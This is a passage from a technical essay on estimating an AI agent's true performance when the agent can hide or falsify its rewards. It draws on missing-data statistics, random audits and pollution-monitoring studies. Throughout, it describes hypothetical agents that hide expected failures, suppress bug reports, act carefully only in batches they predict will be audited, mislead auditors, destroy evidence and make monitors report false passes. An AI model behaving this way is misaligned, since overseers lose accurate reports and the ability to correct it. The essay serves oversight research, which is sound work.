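The hospital data came from patients with sepsis. About 72% lacked a complete 48-hour record, mostly because of early discharge. The shadow variable was the patient's previous score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Weighting raised the estimated value of the doctors' usual treatment from 2.356 to 2.377, and that of the highest-valued computer-trained policy from 5.002 to 5.115. These changes are much smaller than the standard errors of 0.33 and 0.61. An increase was expected because discharged patients were probably healthier, but nobody knows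 the correct figures.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues took 4,490 complete records and deleted parts of them with an artificial dropout rule, so the correct answer was known. Across four policies, the uncorrected estimates were 0.57 to 0.72 below the full-data estimates, and the weighted ones were within 0.09. The artificial rule did not use the earlier coma score, so the shadow variable was valid here too. Real doctors might well consider whether a patient's score is improving when they decide on discharge, which would make the shadow variable invalid.

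### The next state as a shadow variable

Finding a suitable extra measurement is hard, so Wei and colleagues use the next state, which is still in the log when a single reward is missing but the patient stays in hospital. For example, a patient who skips a questionnaire because of worsening symptoms still has blood tests the following day.

Their method requires four main conditions.

- Given the current state, action and reward, recording must not depend on anything that happens later.
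- The next state must be related to the reward.
- Every possible reward must have some chance of being visible, which is positivity over values.
- The next state must vary with the reward in enough different ways to separate all of its possible values, a condition called completeness. With two rewards and two report outcomes, it means only that the report rates for passes and failures differ.

The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, it fits a bridge function to the recorded rewards and uses the bridge values to fill in the missing ones. It then adds the estimated value of the steps that follow and fits this total as a function of the current state and action. To fit the bridge, the algorithm trains it against a second function, which is adjusted to pick out combinations of state, action and reward where the bridge's errors don't average to zero.

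In simulations with 20% to 80% of rewards missing, this method had the smallest error at every sample size, and its error kept falling with more data while most of the alternatives levelled off. Long sequences were harder. With 16 steps, this method's mean squared error stayed below 1, but a weighting method's exceeded 100 when 40% of rewards were missing. Filling gaps with ordinary predictions did even worse, with errors above $10^8$ at 32 steps, because each step's mistakes carried into the step before it. When rewards followed a simple linear formula and 80% were missing, the simpler methods did about as well as the bridge.

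The hospital test used 13,943 sepsis patients with complete rewards. The team hid some of the rewards, leaving good outcomes more likely to stay visible. The policy under evaluation lowered doses when the previous reward was missing, so even its value calculated from the complete data changed with the share of rewards hidden.

| Method | Estimate, 20% missing | Estimate, 80% missing |
|---|---|---|
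| All rewards visible | 2.94 | 2.32 |
| Bridge function | 2.99 | 4.98 |
| Missing rewards ignored | 4.54 | 11.76 |
| Missing rewards predicted from recorded ones | 6.22 | 20.02 |

When 20% of rewards are missing, the bridge estimate is almost exact. At 80%, it is far better than the alternatives but still more than twice the correct value. That error is surprising because the reward was the fall in an organ-failure score from one step to the next, and the recorded state included that score. An analyst could have recovered every missing reward by subtraction. In most training runs the next state is a less direct clue to the reward, so I expect fitting a bridge to be harder there.

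### Signals the agent has already used

A training run offers many signals besides the next state, such as the task's difficulty, the length of the transcript and the agent's stated confidence. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) proves a result that rules out most of them as shadow variables. Suppose a selector predicts the outcome from some characteristics as well as it can, and the outcome is more likely to be recorded when the prediction is higher. Then no characteristic that improves the prediction can be a valid shadow variable, because changing it changes the prediction, and so the chance of recording, even when the outcome stays the same.

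The result came from work on bank lending, where a lender sees repayment only from the applicants it accepts. One German bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants using 13 characteristics. An earlier study, which Bücker co-wrote, used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable because that number had no visible effect on acceptance, but it also had almost no relation to repayment. The study's estimate implied that the odds of acceptance were about 939 times as high for good risks as for bad risks, and Bücker's approximate 95% range for that ratio is 1.6 to 630,000.

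An agent trained with masking gains by hiding the attempts it expects to fail, so it is a selector of this kind. Any signal that helps predict success, and that the agent sees before deciding whether to hide an attempt, is likely to affect that decision. Such signals can still be useful as part of the record $X$, but they can't serve as shadow variables.

Bücker finds some exceptions, such as a characteristic that affects the outcome only in a form the selector can't represent. In one simulation, the selector could use only linear relationships but the outcome depended on the square of a characteristic, which made the square a nearly perfect shadow variable. A characteristic became usable only when the selector could represent none of its effect. A large neural network can represent most such patterns, so this exception probably helps little with language models. A signal that arises after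 the agent has acted is more promising, because the agent can't have used it.

The substitute signal must also be strongly related to the reward. If bug reports followed 15% of failures instead of 60%, the bridge values would be 3 and −17, and the standard error of the hidden pass rate would be about 64 percentage points, which is too large to be useful for a rate between 0 and 100%.

### When the agent affects the signal

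Suppose the low-confidence hider also makes reports less likely after its hidden failures, perhaps by deleting error logs or telling users that a fault is expected. Reports now follow 20% of hidden failures instead of 60%. The 200 hidden episodes produce 4 reports from passes and 32 from failures, a rate of 18%. The bridge gives

$$0.82\times1.2-0.18\times0.8=0.84.$$

The method gives a hidden pass rate of 84% when the true rate is 20%. The corrected figure for the whole policy is 76.8%, which is less accurate than the uncorrected 75%. The first condition of Wei and colleagues doesn't hold here, because the hiding and the later state are now parts of one course of action. That condition is reasonable for patients, whose missed questionnaires don't alter their next blood test.

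Training on bridge values would encourage this behaviour. After hiding a failure, the agent earns 1.2 without a report and −0.8 with one, so preventing a report gains the agent two points, twice the difference between passing and failing. Without suppression, a hidden pass earns 1 on average and a hidden failure earns 0, the same as if they had been scored. With the suppression above, a hidden failure earns 0.8 on average.

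The assumption can also fail without any suppression. Agents may be most confident of failure when their work is obviously broken, and users may report obvious faults more often. If users reported 80% of hidden failures, the hidden report rate would be 66% and the estimated pass rate would be −12%, which is impossible and so reveals the problem. With these figures, any hidden report rate outside 10–60% contradicts the assumption, apart from sampling error. Complete suppression would also be detectable, since the report rate would fall to 2% and the estimated pass rate would be 116%, but partial suppression gives a believable estimate.

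Chen and colleagues offer a sensitivity analysis for such violations. The analysis assumes that, among cases with the same outcome and record, the odds of a missing outcome at each value of the signal are within a chosen factor of the odds for all those cases together. In the suppression example, the resulting range includes the true 20% only if the overseer allows a factor of nearly three.

### When every failure is hidden

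If the agent hides every failure, the record contains no scored failures to show how often failures lead to reports. Suppose that in the earlier record of 60 passes and 40 blanks, reports follow 6 of the passes and 24 of the blanks. The bridge equation for passes remains, but there is no longer one for failures.

The signal still narrows the worst-case bounds. If passes lead to reports 10% of the time, whether scored or hidden, the 60% report rate among the blanks must come largely from failures. All 40 blanks are failures if failures lead to reports 60% of the time, and about 22 are if failures always lead to reports. The true pass rate is therefore between 60% and 78%, instead of between 60% and 100%. This would rule out a pass rate of 90% but would not identify the correct figure of 60%.

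Chen and colleagues develop bounds for signals that are too weak or too coarse to give a single answer, though they assume that every outcome has some chance of being recorded. They use language models to rate customer-service conversations and treat the ratings as shadow variables. In experiments based on real conversations, the bounds were about 89% narrower with the model ratings than without them. Once the customer's actual rating was known, the model ratings added little to predictions of who would respond, which supports treating them as shadow variables in that setting.

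### Choosing a signal the agent can't reach

One could apply this approach to AI agents by having a second model rate every unscored transcript. But the agent writes the transcript, and the doubts that led it to hide a result may show in the text. It could also learn to write transcripts that get good ratings. Files left in the sandbox have a similar weakness, since the agent can edit them.

Better signals come after the agent's work is over, from people or systems it can't contact. Examples are a later build that fails because of the agent's code, a maintainer who reverts the change, and a customer who asks for a refund. These people should not know whether the episode had a score, and nobody should use the signal to train the agent or choose between its versions. Even then, the agent can influence the signal through its work, for example by writing code whose faults take months to appear.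 The signal may also arrive after several updates have replaced the policy that did the work.

### Detecting hiding or correcting for it

In the bug-report example, reports follow 50% of hidden episodes but only 22.5% of scored ones. This difference suggests that the agent hides its failures but doesn't prove it, because rewards could also be missing at random given the record, including the report. Among scored episodes, a third of those with a report passed, as did 87% of those without. If rewards are missing at random, the same rates apply to the hidden episodes, which gives about 120 hidden passes and an overall pass rate of 72%, above the old policy's 70%. Treating the report as a shadow variable instead gives an overall pass rate of 64%, well below the old policy's.

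Both models fit the data exactly, as the equal-fit theorem implies. They differ in why hidden episodes attract more reports. In the 72% version, users report hidden episodes more often whatever the result, perhaps because a crash annoys them even when the work is correct. The shadow-variable model rules out that explanation by assumption, so its result is evidence of selective hiding only to someone who accepts the assumption.

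A randomised instrument provides stronger evidence. In the server example, random assignment made the two groups of episodes comparable. If rewards were missing at random, the groups' average recorded rewards should therefore have matched among tasks with the same record. Provided that the server itself doesn't affect the reward, a difference larger than chance would explain is evidence of selective recording, whether or not the errors are normal. Heckman's assumption of normal errors is needed only to calculate the size of the correction. Matching averages wouldn't show that the agent hid nothing, because they also occur when the instrument doesn't change what the agent hides, as with the random grader shortages.

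## Random audits and tests for selective hiding

Bug reports and randomised servers give an overseer only indirect evidence about hidden rewards, but the overseer can also check some of the hidden episodes directly. If the overseer picks these episodes at random, their average reward estimates the average for all hidden episodes, whatever made the rewards go missing.

### Following up a random sample

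The idea comes from postal surveys. *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1946; reprinted in part in 2004) proposed mailing cheap questionnaires and then interviewing a random subsample of the people who hadn't replied. Statisticians call this double sampling. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) applies it to hospital records, where patients who have had weight-loss surgery often leave their health plan before anyone records their later weight.

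The recorded data could not separate the hard-task hider from the low-confidence hider because they contain nothing about $P(R\mid X,O=0)$, the distribution of hidden rewards. Let $D=1$ if an audit obtains the true reward of a hidden episode. If the overseer draws the audited episodes at random, then

$$P(R\mid X,O=0)=P(R\mid X,O=0,D=1),$$

and the right-hand side is observable. Levis and colleagues prove that two assumptions are enough for identification. Among hidden cases with the same record, whether the audit succeeds must not depend on the outcome, and every hidden case must have some minimum chance of a successful audit. These are missing at random and positivity again, applied to the audit. The overseer controls the audit, so no model of the agent is necessary.

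If each hidden episode has the same audit probability $\eta$, the estimate of the pass rate over $n$ episodes is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[O_iR_i+(1-O_i)\frac{D_iR_i}{\eta}\right].$$

A scored episode counts once and an audited one counts $1/\eta$ times. When the overseer audits a fixed number of hidden episodes, this equals the scored share times the scored pass rate, plus the hidden share times the audited pass rate. Its variance is approximately

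$$\frac1n\left[\sigma^2+p_0\,\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\,\sigma_0^2\right],$$

where $p_0$ is the hidden share, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward over all episodes and $\sigma_0^2$ is its variance among hidden ones. The first term would remain even if every episode had a score. The second is the extra uncertainty from auditing only some of the hidden episodes, and it disappears when $\eta=1$.

Suppose the overseer audits 50 of the 200 hidden episodes in the example record and 10 of them pass. The estimated pass rate is $0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.2=0.64$. With $\eta=1/4$, the variance is $(0.2304+0.2\times3\times0.16)/1000$, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% interval of 60.5% to 67.5%. The new policy is an estimated 6 points worse than the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 10.5 points. The hard-task hider left the same record, but about 28 of its 50 audited episodes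 would have passed, which would give an estimated pass rate of about 71%.

### What an audit costs and what it saves

Without an audit, the worst-case bounds on the new policy's pass rate are 20 points apart, and running thousands more episodes does not bring them closer. Fifty audits replace them with an interval 7 points wide.

Hansen and Hurwitz also worked out how many cases to follow up on a given budget. Let $c$ be the average cost of an ordinary episode and $c_a$ the cost of an audit. The audit probability that gives the smallest variance is

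$$\eta^*=\sqrt{\frac{c}{c_a}\cdot\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma^2-p_0\sigma_0^2}},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With the figures above, the overseer should audit about 90% of hidden episodes if an audit costs the same as an ordinary episode, 28% if it costs ten times as much, and 9% if it costs a hundred times as much. So even expensive audits, such as an hour of an expert's time, are worth doing for some of the hidden episodes.

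The number of audits needed also depends on the hidden share, $p_0$. With many hidden episodes, $m$ audits of a pass/fail reward add a margin of at most $0.98\,p_0/\sqrt m$ to the estimate. Keeping this margin below two percentage points takes about 24 audits if 10% of rewards are hidden, 96 if 20% are and 384 if 40% are, so halving the hidden share cuts the audits needed to a quarter.

### When the agent can foresee the audit, influence it or destroy the evidence

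*The agent must not be able to predict which episodes the overseer will audit.* US air-quality rules let some monitors run on a fixed schedule of one day in six. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data and found that air quality was significantly worse on unmonitored days, because pollution fell briefly on monitored days.

Suppose the overseer audits the hidden episodes in every fourth batch, and the agent can recognise those batches from a date in the prompt or the name of a server. The agent works carefully in those batches, so 30 of the 50 audited episodes pass, but only 30 of the other 150 hidden episodes do. From the audit, the overseer estimates that the new policy's pass rate is 72%, above the old policy's 70%, but its true rate is 66%. The overseer can prevent this by drawing the sample after the episodes have ended, using random numbers the agent can't access. The agent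 may know the audit rate, as long as it can't tell which episodes will be audited.

*The agent must not be able to influence the audit's result.* *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) studies a Chinese reform that transferred pollution-monitoring stations from local governments to outside firms chosen by the central government. The paper's slides report that monitoring firms became 16.6 percentage points more likely to win contracts from the governments they monitored, from a base rate of 12.5%. After such contracts, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6%, while satellite measures didn't change. In the example, 40 of the 50 audited episodes failed. If the agent's leftover files misled the auditor into passing 15 of those 40, the estimate would rise to 70% and the new policy would appear to match the old one.

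*The outcome must still exist, and the audit must measure the same outcome as the missing score.* *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) calls the second requirement outcome stability. It can fail if people answer differently in person than by mail, or if much time passes before the follow-up. An agent can violate the first requirement by destroying the outcome. Suppose the low-confidence hider deletes its work after 120 of its 160 hidden failures. The hidden episodes that can still be audited are 40 passes and 40 failures, so an overseer who samples only from these finds a 50% pass rate among them and estimates an overall rate of 70%.

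An overseer who samples from all 200 hidden episodes would find about 10 passes, 10 failures and 30 episodes with nothing left to test. Counting those 30 first as failures and then as passes gives a range of 64% to 76%. Coppock and colleagues recommend such bounds when some follow-ups fail. In their survey experiment, 536 of 1,980 people didn't answer a second questionnaire. The researchers offered more money to a random 100 of them, and 72 replied. On a scale from 0 to 6, this narrowed the bounds on the effect of a news article from 3.25 points wide to 0.91 points wide, but they still included zero.

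Levis and colleagues point out that patients can refuse a telephone interview, but researchers can read a medical chart or scan without the patients' participation. For the same reason, an audit of an AI agent should use files the system automatically copied to a place the agent can't reach. Asking the agent to submit its work again would give it a second chance to hide the result.

### Finishing answers and replaying crashes

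If a response was truncated, the overseer can reload the same version of the model, give it the text it had written and let it continue under a higher limit. If the model can't see the limit and the sampling settings are unchanged, the continuation is a random draw from what it would have written without truncation. The resulting score measures what the policy would earn under the higher limit, not its value to users who face the original limit.

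Generating a new answer to the same prompt is a less reliable test. Suppose every task in the example has a 64% chance of success and the agent hides individual attempts that are going badly. Only 20% of the hidden attempts would have passed, compared with 64% of fresh attempts. An overseer who audited with fresh attempts would calculate a success rate of $0.6+0.2\times0.64=72.8\%$ and prefer the wrong policy.

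A crashed episode can have the same problem. If the agent had already submitted its files, the overseer can test saved copies on a clean server. If the crash came earlier, the overseer can replay the recorded actions up to that point and let the agent continue. If the crash recurs during a replay on a server with no other episodes, the agent's code probably caused it. If the software keeps a list of dropped episodes, replaying a random sample of them would therefore give a rough estimate of how often a rule like CANOPY's is wrong.

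In the closest recent experiments, researchers retested whole policies under higher limits instead of finishing a sample of the interrupted episodes. In one, He and colleagues retested models trained under an 8K cap. In another, Pu and colleagues raised the limits from 50 turns and 32K tokens to 100 turns and 61K tokens. The share of tasks completed rose from 79.5% to 83.2% on the standard test set and from 54.6% to 66.1% on a harder one. The low limits therefore seem to have prevented some successes, especially on hard tasks. However, the agent started every task afresh and the sampling temperature also changed, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the interrupted attempts would have passed.

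Finishing a sample of the cut-off answers can take little extra compute. In the run by He and colleagues where about 40% of early responses reached the 8K-token cap, continuing one in ten of those to 32K would have added an average of at most about 960 tokens per response across all responses.

### Testing for selective hiding with audited episodes

The audit also allows a direct test of whether rewards are missing at random. In *An integrated approach to test for missing not at random*, Noonan, Adediran and colleagues (2022) combine the recorded cases with the recovered ones and fit a regression that uses the record and the outcome to predict which cases were originally missing. If the outcome still helps to predict missingness after accounting for the record, the data are missing not at random.

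Recovering only a sample of the missing cases could distort such a regression. Noonan and colleagues prove that in a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds, this sampling changes only the constant term and leaves the coefficient on the outcome the same, if the follow-up is random within the range of cases under study. With other common forms of regression, the analyst has to discard a matching share of the recorded cases.

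In the example, the scored episodes contain 600 passes and 200 failures, and the audited episodes contain 10 passes and 40 failures. The odds that a reward was originally hidden are $(40/200)/(10/600)=12$ times as high for a failure as for a pass, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 24. Auditing only a quarter of the hidden episodes reduces both hidden counts by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

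Task difficulty might explain some of that ratio, so the overseer should also compare tasks with the same label. Suppose 45 of the audited episodes were on hard tasks and 9 of those episodes passed. The scored hard tasks had 168 passes and 152 failures, which gives a ratio of 4.4 and an interval of about 2 to 9. Hiding is therefore selective even among hard tasks, although an unrecorded difference in difficulty could still be the cause.

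A small random follow-up may have too few cases in the range where the test is most informative. Noonan and colleagues therefore choose follow-up cases from that range to maximise the test's power. This choice can make it harder to estimate the overall pass rate. If the overseer audits only hard tasks, the rewards for hidden easy tasks remain unidentified. Auditing hard tasks at a higher rate and easy ones at a lower rate allows the overseer to both run the test and estimate the pass rate, as long as the analyst weights each audited episode according to its audit probability.

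### Pollution monitors that stopped before bad days

Some tests need no audit. If an agent hides expected failures, data should go missing more often when failure was predictable before the episode began. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) looked for this pattern in US air-pollution data in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*.

State and local governments run the monitors that show whether they comply with federal air standards, and violations lead to expensive restrictions. A monitor can typically miss up to 25% of its required readings each quarter. Federal regulators leave out the missing days, much as masking leaves out unscored episodes. Many of the agencies that run monitors also forecast pollution and issue public alerts when they expect a bad day, so the researchers had a dated record of what each agency expected.

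The study began with a monitor on a Jersey City firehouse that stopped for 13 days in September 2013, around the time officials deliberately created a traffic jam near the George Washington Bridge. Federal officials blamed an equipment malfunction. Mu and colleagues examined 21 alerts in the city between 2007 and 2014. They compared the share of days that had data within three days of an alert to the share 11 to 30 days before or after it. The share near alerts was 10.1 percentage points below the normal level of 88%. On the alert day and the day before, it was 28.6 points below normal, a reduction of about a third.

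To check whether chance could explain this, they moved the 21 alerts to random dates 5,000 times and repeated the calculation. Only 1.4% of these placebo results were as extreme as the real one.

They then tested 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, using data from 2004 to 2015. The test flagged 11.7% of them, or about 159, compared with the 68 or so expected by chance at the 5% level. The excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of the flagged monitors. In the Phoenix area, the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors. Monitors in counties that violated the federal standards were 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged, which is consistent with governments skipping more bad days when they had more to lose.

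Readings from other monitors within 20 miles gave estimates for 38.6% of the missing fine-particle values. At the flagged monitors, these estimates included more very polluted days than the recorded data did. At the other monitors, missing and recorded days looked alike. The estimates cover only places with a neighbouring monitor, so this isn't a random audit, but governments could not have controlled the estimates by switching off one instrument. Mu and colleagues also consider satellite measurements as a remedy in the journal version of their paper, published in 2026.

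### Why clustered gaps are only suggestive

An overseer could use the same design with an agent. Before each episode, the overseer would estimate the agent's chance of failure using a probe, a second model or the agent's past results on similar tasks. The overseer would then compare the share of missing rewards between episodes with high and low predicted risk, and shuffle the predictions to see how large a difference chance could produce. Testing many checkpoints and task types would produce some false alarms, so the overseer would have to correct for the number of tests, as the pollution study did.

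But rewards can go missing more often on hard tasks even when nobody is hiding them. Hard tasks take more turns, use more memory and produce longer answers. If a server has a 1% chance of failing at each turn, rewards would be missing about four times as often in 50-turn episodes as in 10-turn ones, even though the failures are unrelated to the quality of the work. In the example record, rewards are missing for 4% of easy tasks and 36% of hard ones under both the hard-task hider and the low-confidence hider, so this test can't distinguish the two hiders.

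The pollution study faced similar objections. Federal officials suggested that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a bad pollution episode. Mu and colleagues reply that maintenance at that point would have made the monitors miss the peaks they were meant to record. They also trained several models to predict missing days from the weather, and none did better than always predicting that data would be present. These checks make innocent explanations less likely, but they don't establish intent.

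Unlike the pollution researchers, engineers can change the incentive. They could train two copies of one model on the same tasks and servers, masking missing rewards for one copy and scoring them as zero for the other. If missing rewards came to cluster on predicted failures only in the masked copy, the way they were handled would be the likely cause. That wouldn't show deliberate hiding, because masking can also make answers longer, and longer answers are more likely to hit a cap.

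### Whether the missing share rises during training

Another warning sign is a rising share of episodes with missing rewards, which masking can cause. To measure the rise, the overseer should run early and late checkpoints on the same tasks and servers, with the same limits. With 1,000 episodes per checkpoint, a rise from 10% to 20% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Comparing training batches is less reliable because engineers often change the tasks and the length cap during a run.

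A stable or falling share of missing scores does not rule out selective hiding. Suppose an early policy loses 200 scores in 1,000 at random and passes 75% of the rest, so its true pass rate is also 75%. A later policy loses only 100, all of them failures, and also passes 75% of its scored episodes, but its true pass rate is 67.5%. The missing share has halved, yet the recorded pass rate is now 7.5 points too high. Auditing even 20 missing episodes at each checkpoint would probably reveal this, since about 15 of the early policy's would pass and none of the later policy's would. The overseer has to repeat the audit at each checkpoint because training changes the policy.

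### Using audited outcomes in training

The same weights can give a learning algorithm a fair reward for hidden episodes. Let $q$ be any prediction of the hidden reward made without using the audit. The algorithm can train on

$$\tilde R=OR+(1-O)\left[q+\frac{D(R-q)}{\eta}\right].$$

For a hidden episode, the average of $\tilde R$ over the random audit draw is exactly $R$, even if $q$ is a poor prediction. With $q=0.2$ and $\eta=1/4$, an unaudited episode gets 0.2, an audited pass gets 3.4 and an audited failure gets −0.6. A hidden pass therefore averages 1 and a hidden failure 0, the same as if both had been scored. Hiding an episode doesn't change its expected reward, so training on $\tilde R$ doesn't encourage hiding.

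Random audits add noise to the reward. With $q=0$, an audited pass is worth 4 when the audit rate is 1 in 4 and 100 when it is 1 in 100. A good prediction reduces this noise. Group-relative scoring also needs to change, because dividing by the group's standard deviation would make the size of every advantage depend on which episodes were audited. It could instead compare each attempt with the average of the others, without that division. The audit has to finish before the update, which is feasible for a program that reruns tests but probably not for a human review that takes a week.

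Regulators have sometimes used a harsher rule. In the US Acid Rain Program, if a power plant records less than 90% of its hourly sulphur dioxide emissions, the missing hours get the highest value from the previous 720 hours. According to Mu and colleagues, observers credit this approach with the programme's near-perfect compliance. Scoring hidden episodes as zero is the pass/fail equivalent. It is simpler than audit-based rewards and adds no audit noise, but it gives the agent nothing for sound work lost to a server fault, so audit-based rewards are most useful when such losses are common.

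They also give the agent a reason to mislead the auditor. If the auditor wrongly passes a fraction $e$ of hidden failures, a hidden failure earns an average reward of $e$. Training then favours hiding failures whenever the auditor is easier to fool than the ordinary grader. An overseer who trains on audited outcomes should therefore keep a second random set of audits, done by a different auditor, and use it only to evaluate the policy.

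## Hiding an outcome compared with falsifying it

An overseer who audits only the unscored episodes assumes that every recorded score is correct. That is reasonable if the monitor is accurate and the agent can at most stop it from reporting. If the agent can also change the monitor's reading, some recorded scores may be wrong.

### Silence and wrong values

Let $M$ be the monitor's report on an episode whose true reward is $R$. The agent hides the outcome if its behaviour makes the report blank ($M=\bot$), which gives $O=0$. It falsifies the outcome, or tampers with it, if its behaviour makes $M$ a number other than $R$, which gives $O=1$. The corrections in earlier sections assume that $R$ is known whenever $O=1$, so they treat a falsified score as genuine.

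The low-confidence hider leaves 200 doubtful episodes blank, and 40 of them would have passed. Suppose a second agent does the same work but makes the monitor report all 200 as passes.

| The 200 doubtful episodes | Scored | Passes | Blanks | Recorded pass rate | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left blank | 800 | 600 | 200 | 75% | 64% |
| Reported as passes | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 80% | 64% |

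In the first case, the overseer can see from the blanks that outcomes are missing. Counting the blanks gives worst-case bounds of 60% to 80%, which contain the true rate, and auditors know which episodes to check. In the second case, the record is complete, and nothing in it would prompt an audit.

### Erasures and errors

Suppose three reliable sensors each report whether an episode passed, and the overseer accepts the majority report. If the agent silences two sensors, the overseer still gets the right answer from the third. But the overseer can tolerate only one falsified report, because two would outvote the remaining correct one.

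Coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, generalizes this result. An erasure is a symbol that arrives blank, and an error is one that arrives as a different symbol. A code is a set of permitted messages, and its distance $d$ is the smallest number of positions in which two of them differ. The three sensors have two permitted messages, pass-pass-pass and fail-fail-fail, so $d=3$.

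After $d-1$ erasures, any two permitted messages still differ in at least one legible position, so the receiver can tell which one the sender chose. Errors are harder to correct. With $e$ errors, the received message differs from the true one in $e$ positions and from any other permitted message in at least $d-e$. The true message is certain to be the closest only if $e<d-e$. So a code with distance $d$ corrects up to $d-1$ erasures but only $\lfloor (d-1)/2\rfloor$ errors. If $s$ erasures and $e$ errors occur together, the receiver can correct them all when

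$$s+2e<d.$$

Correcting one false reading takes as much redundancy as filling in two missing ones. A single pass/fail score has no redundancy ($d=1$), so the overseer can't recover it whether it is hidden or falsified. In that case, the only advantage of a missing score is that the overseer can see it is missing.

This result assumes that the sensors the agent leaves alone are accurate. If they sometimes err, an agent can produce a false result just by silencing sensors. Suppose there are three sensors, each wrong 10% of the time independently of the others, and the agent sees the readings before it chooses which to silence. After a failed episode, the probability that at least one sensor reads "pass" is $1-0.9^3$, or 27%, and the agent can then silence any that read "fail". A majority vote of all three would be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

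### Two models of contaminated data

Ma and colleagues study the same contrast in large samples. In their models, an adversary cannot influence a random share $1-\epsilon$ of the data, where each value is visible with a fixed probability $q$. The models differ in what the adversary can do to the remaining share $\epsilon$.

- Under arbitrary contamination, the adversary can enter anything, including invented values.
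- Under realisable contamination, every value is genuine, but the adversary decides which ones to show and can base that decision on the value itself.

The second model covers hiding. It implies that the chance of seeing any given value lies between $q(1-\epsilon)$ and $q(1-\epsilon)+\epsilon$. Their real example is an income survey in which people with low or high incomes responded less often. Administrative records show that the response rate stayed between 60% and 85% at every income level, which corresponds to $\epsilon=0.25$ and $q=0.8$.

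Under arbitrary contamination, the worst-case error in estimating an average becomes infinite once

$$\epsilon\ge\frac{q}{1+q}.$$

At this threshold, invented values can be as numerous as the visible genuine values from the untouched share. The threshold is 50% if nothing is missing from that share and about 44% if a fifth is missing. Pass/fail scores can't produce an infinite error, but they become just as uninformative. If half of the scores may be invented and the record shows 50% passes, the true pass rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Under realisable contamination, the threshold rises towards 100% as the sample grows.

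Below these thresholds, the error depends on the effective contamination level, $\kappa=\epsilon/(q(1-\epsilon))$, and on what the analyst knows about the distribution of the true values. The table gives the squared error due to contamination, omitting constants. Ordinary sampling error adds to this in every case. In the table, $\sigma^2$ is the variance (or a similar measure of spread), and $N=nq(1-\epsilon)$ is the expected number of visible values from the untouched share.

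| True values | Arbitrary contamination | Realisable contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (normal) | $\sigma^2\kappa^2$ | $\sigma^2\log^2(1+\kappa)/\log N$ |
| Sub-Gaussian (tails at least as thin as a Gaussian's) | $\sigma^2\kappa^2\log(1/\kappa)$ | $\sigma^2\min\{\kappa^2,\log(1+\kappa)\}$ |
| Any shape with finite variance | $\sigma^2\kappa$ | $\sigma^2\min\{\kappa^2,\kappa\}$ |

If $\kappa=0.1$ and we assume only that the variance is finite, the squared error is about $0.1\sigma^2$ when the adversary can invent values and $0.01\sigma^2$ when it can only hide them. More data reduces the contamination error only when the distribution is Gaussian and the contamination is realisable. In that case, the estimate converges to the true average even if the adversary controls most of the data.

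### Why a known shape helps

Ma and colleagues show that an analyst can estimate the average of a Gaussian as the midpoint between the largest and smallest visible values. This works because the density falls so steeply in the tails that a shift in the average greatly changes the number of extreme values. The adversary can reduce the number of visible values at any point only by a limited factor, too little to disguise the shift. Near the centre, a shift changes the density only slightly, so selective hiding can conceal it.

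Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional estimation with missing data*, emphasise this dependence on the tails, which makes the error fall very slowly as $N$ grows. Increasing $N$ from a thousand to a million only halves the squared contamination error in the table. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, express the same limitation as a sample size. Reducing the error to $\delta$ standard deviations requires a number of observations that grows exponentially in $1/\delta^2$, so halving the error multiplies the exponent by four. Both papers also give evidence that, when each observation contains many measurements, any reasonably fast algorithm needs far more data than this.

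The analyst may not know how much of the data is subject to selective hiding. Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data*, calculate how much wider this makes confidence intervals. Suppose a fixed share of Gaussian data is in fact missing completely at random. If the analyst knows this, the best confidence interval shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If not, it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, and if the standard deviation is also unknown, it stops shrinking at some fixed length. An overseer studying a new policy would usually know neither the standard deviation nor how much of the data is subject to selective hiding.

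Pass/fail rewards have no tails, so an overseer can't use the Gaussian method with them. Knowing that some of the data is beyond the agent's control still helps a little. Suppose every episode in the example record, pass or fail, had at least a 70% chance of getting a score. Then the 200 scored failures imply at most 286 failures in total (200/0.7). The true pass rate is between 71.4% and 80%, so the new policy is better than the old one, which passed 70%. More episodes would not narrow this range.

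The conclusion depends on the guaranteed minimum chance that a failure gets a score. If that minimum is below two-thirds, the new policy could be worse than the old one. If the agent hides every failure, there is no guaranteed minimum. If the overseer knows which episodes the agent couldn't affect, averaging the scores from those episodes is simpler, as in an audit.

### When software treats silence as success

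Whether silencing a monitor hides a result or falsifies it also depends on the software that reads the monitor. If the software records a pass whenever it finds no failure message, an agent can falsify a result just by doing so. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that received credit for passes even though the tests had not properly run.

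Software that replaces a blank with any default value $v$ and stores $O=1$ records a false score whenever $v\ne R$. In pass/fail training, a default of zero at least gives the agent no reason to hide failures, whereas a default of "pass" rewards it for every failure it can hide. Storing $O$ separately keeps both false zeros and false passes out of the record.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

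People can also assign a score when information is missing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters judge the agent's attempts and the agent learns from their judgements. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of each attempt. In one example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. A rater who sees an empty log has to guess whether the agent has hidden an error.

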